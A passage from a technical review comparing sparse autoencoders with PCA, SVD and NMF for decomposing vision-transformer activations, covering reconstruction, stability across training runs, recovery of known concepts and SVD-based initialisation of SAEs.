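Predictions can also change despite good reconstruction, as they can with truncated components. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaces all 12 MLPs of a CLIP model with sparse approximations. Accuracy on a set of icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but the model's first choice changed for almost 10% of the images.

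### Reconstruction with the same number of coefficients

SAEs reconstruct the data much better than PCA when both can use the same number of coefficients per input. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the two on vectors that describe satellite images. One set of vectors has 64 dimensions, the same as a head in ViT-L-14. With 16 coefficients, PCA explained 69.6% of the variance and the best SAE explained 97.3%.

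This is consistent with the Eckart–Young theorem, because PCA uses the same 16 directions for every input, while the SAE picks about 16 out of 1,024 for each one. The SAE's reconstructions can therefore span all 64 dimensions. The choice of features also carries information, about 116 bits for 16 out of 1,024. An SAE whose directions were frozen during training still explained 77.5%, so part of the advantage comes from having many directions to choose from.

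A fairer baseline selects PCA components separately for each input, as SAEs do with their features. Delisle and Tan included an adaptive version of PCA in their work on language models, and SAEs with 64 active features still did better. Those SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

### Stability across runs

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting points lead to different features. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured this on DINOv2 in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), using dictionaries of 2,000 directions with about 200 active at a time. To compare two runs, they matched each direction in one run to a direction in the other, choosing the best overall pairing, and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

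| Method | Variance explained (%) | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with activation penalty | 83.9 | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.542 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.927 |

The two versions of NMF allow negative data. The archetypal SAE, the paper's own proposal, keeps every direction close to weighted averages of real data points. It appears to combine the accuracy of an SAE with the stability of NMF.

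Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that this stability arose because the archetypal runs had all started from the same directions, while the ordinary SAEs had started from random ones. On DINOv2 patches from pictures of rabbits, the average cosine distance between two runs was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs and 0.243 for archetypal ones. When the ordinary SAEs also started from shared directions, their distance fell to 0.068. In a language model, with random starts for both, the archetypal runs were further apart than the ordinary ones, at about 0.35 compared with 0.17. The vision test used only one class of images, but it shows that agreement between runs is weak evidence of a stable method when the runs start from the same directions.

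SVD has no random starting point, so it produces the same components each time it is run on the same data, but those components can change with a different sample of images. In 2023, Fel and colleagues applied PCA, NMF and K-means to the last layer of three convolutional networks, one class at a time, and measured how much the directions differed between subsets of 1,000 images. The table gives the results for ResNet50.

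| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Difference between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

PCA had the lowest error, as the theory predicts, but it was the least stable of the three methods in all three networks. Nearly equal singular values probably explain much of this instability. If the comparison counted a component and its negative as different, that would also have made only PCA look less stable. The features came from single classes, where the researchers expect PCA to do worst. A dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog adds little variance, so PCA may miss it. They note that perpendicular directions may be more appropriate when all classes are studied together, as they usually are for attention heads.

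### Do sparse autoencoders find the right concepts?

A method can be stable without finding the model's concepts. In the two-concept example, SVD gives the same two mixtures every time. Testing whether a method finds the right concepts requires data with known concepts.

Fel and colleagues built such a test in 2025 from collages of four objects, such as different kinds of gems. They fed the collages to a vision model, extracted as many directions as there were objects, and checked how well the best single direction for each object predicted whether that object was present.

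| Method | DINOv2 | SigLIP | ViT trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.798 | 0.806 | 0.808 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.830 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| TopK SAE | 0.814 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.962 |

The ordinary SAE beat PCA by less than three percentage points in these models, and PCA was slightly ahead on ResNet50. None of the first three methods did very well. The sets had 9 to 20 objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. The archetypal SAE did much better, and the criticism of its stability does not account for this result.

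The test didn't let SAEs use their main advantage, because the dictionaries had no more directions than there were objects. But it is one of the few direct comparisons of SVD and SAEs on vision transformers, and it gives little reason to think that an ordinary SAE would recover concepts much more reliably than SVD.

### The case for SVD

For a fixed dataset, SVD has only one solution, apart from signs, as long as the singular values differ. It needs no training, and nobody has to choose a dictionary size, a penalty or a random seed. It also gives the best reconstruction for a given number of shared directions.

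SVD also needs less data. In 2025, Fel and colleagues trained their DINOv2 dictionaries for 50 passes, each over more than 250 million patch tokens. A contribution matrix has one row per image, so the whole ImageNet training set would provide only 1.28 million rows.

The objection from overlapping concepts applies to naming, removing or amplifying a single component, but not to every use of SVD. In the two-concept example, the two components span the same plane as the concepts, so keeping both components preserves both concepts exactly.

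Some single directions found by SVD seem to have separate functions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) factored the weight matrices of language models and learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each singular direction. Training kept the predictions close to the original model's while pushing as many of these weights as possible towards zero. A small subset of directions was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on simple tasks, and heads with one known role combined several subfunctions along different directions. On a pronoun task, for example, changing the strength of certain directions moved the prediction towards "he" or "she". As with ResiDual, a comparison with randomly rotated directions would strengthen this evidence.

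### When singular vectors match features

Perpendicular directions would be the right units if training made the model represent important concepts in perpendicular directions. The simulations by Franco and colleagues show how this could happen. Their simplified model represents 20 features in 10 dimensions and is trained to recover the strength of each feature. Without an attention head, the features form ten pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions.

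After the researchers added a head that had to recognise one pair of features (one in each token), those two features became perpendicular to all the others, and the head's leading singular vectors lined up with them. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to recognise 20 such pairs, and all 40 features lined up with singular vectors. When there were more relevant features than the head had dimensions, some features had to share dimensions, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

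These results are about the query-key matrix, so they do not show that the principal components of a head's contributions match concepts. Even in the query-key matrix, a singular vector can differ from the feature it detects. If the two concepts in the earlier example were the only features in a token, the theorem of Franco and colleagues would give (0.8, −0.6) as the singular vector for the first concept. This direction is perpendicular to the second concept but 37 degrees from the first.

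In the language model Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for a head's preference for one token over the others. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values the same removed the effect, so it depends on the directions. The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, which is another reason not to equate a direction's singular value with its importance.

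### SVD as a first step

SVD and dictionary learning can also be combined. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* first reduces the contributions of each neuron-head pair to one principal component, then describes that component as a sum of a few text directions. The text directions can overlap, so the component does not have to represent a single concept.

In language models, SVD can make SAE training more efficient. Wang and colleagues studied dead features, which they define as features that never activate over 10 million tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs had more dead features when trained on activations with a lower effective rank, including the attention outputs of every layer. This is probably because many of the features' random starting directions point largely into dimensions that the attention output barely uses.

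Their remedy is to compute the leading singular vectors of the attention output and project the SAE's starting directions onto them:

W_d ← V Vᵀ W_d

where the columns of V are the leading singular vectors and the columns of W_d are the SAE's features. The encoder starts as the transpose of the result. Training can then move the features anywhere, including out of the subspace, and they do not have to be perpendicular.

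For SAEs with about a million features, this starting point and a different optimiser together reduced the share of dead features from 87% to less than 1%. The starting point alone improved reconstruction at every size tested, but it left many dead features in the million-feature SAEs. The gains were marginal for activations without a clear low-rank structure. Wang and colleagues say they have not established whether low rank causes dead features.

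Delisle and Tan use SVD to address a different problem, the dominant first component that massive activations create. An SAE can reconstruct a vector along (1, 0) with one feature in that direction, or with two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) whose vertical parts cancel. TopK training doesn't favor either solution, so different runs find different combinations. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second run.

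Training without the first component and adding it back afterwards largely solved this. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features with a counterpart rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Over the whole dictionary, the share remained at 44–68%, so SVD removed only one source of instability. Late CLIP heads should benefit less because their first component is much smaller.

For a single head in ViT-L-14, an SAE can take the 64 or so component scores as its input instead of the 768 output numbers. The researcher should keep all the components with nonzero variance, because dropping the smallest ones could remove rare concepts before the SAE can learn them.
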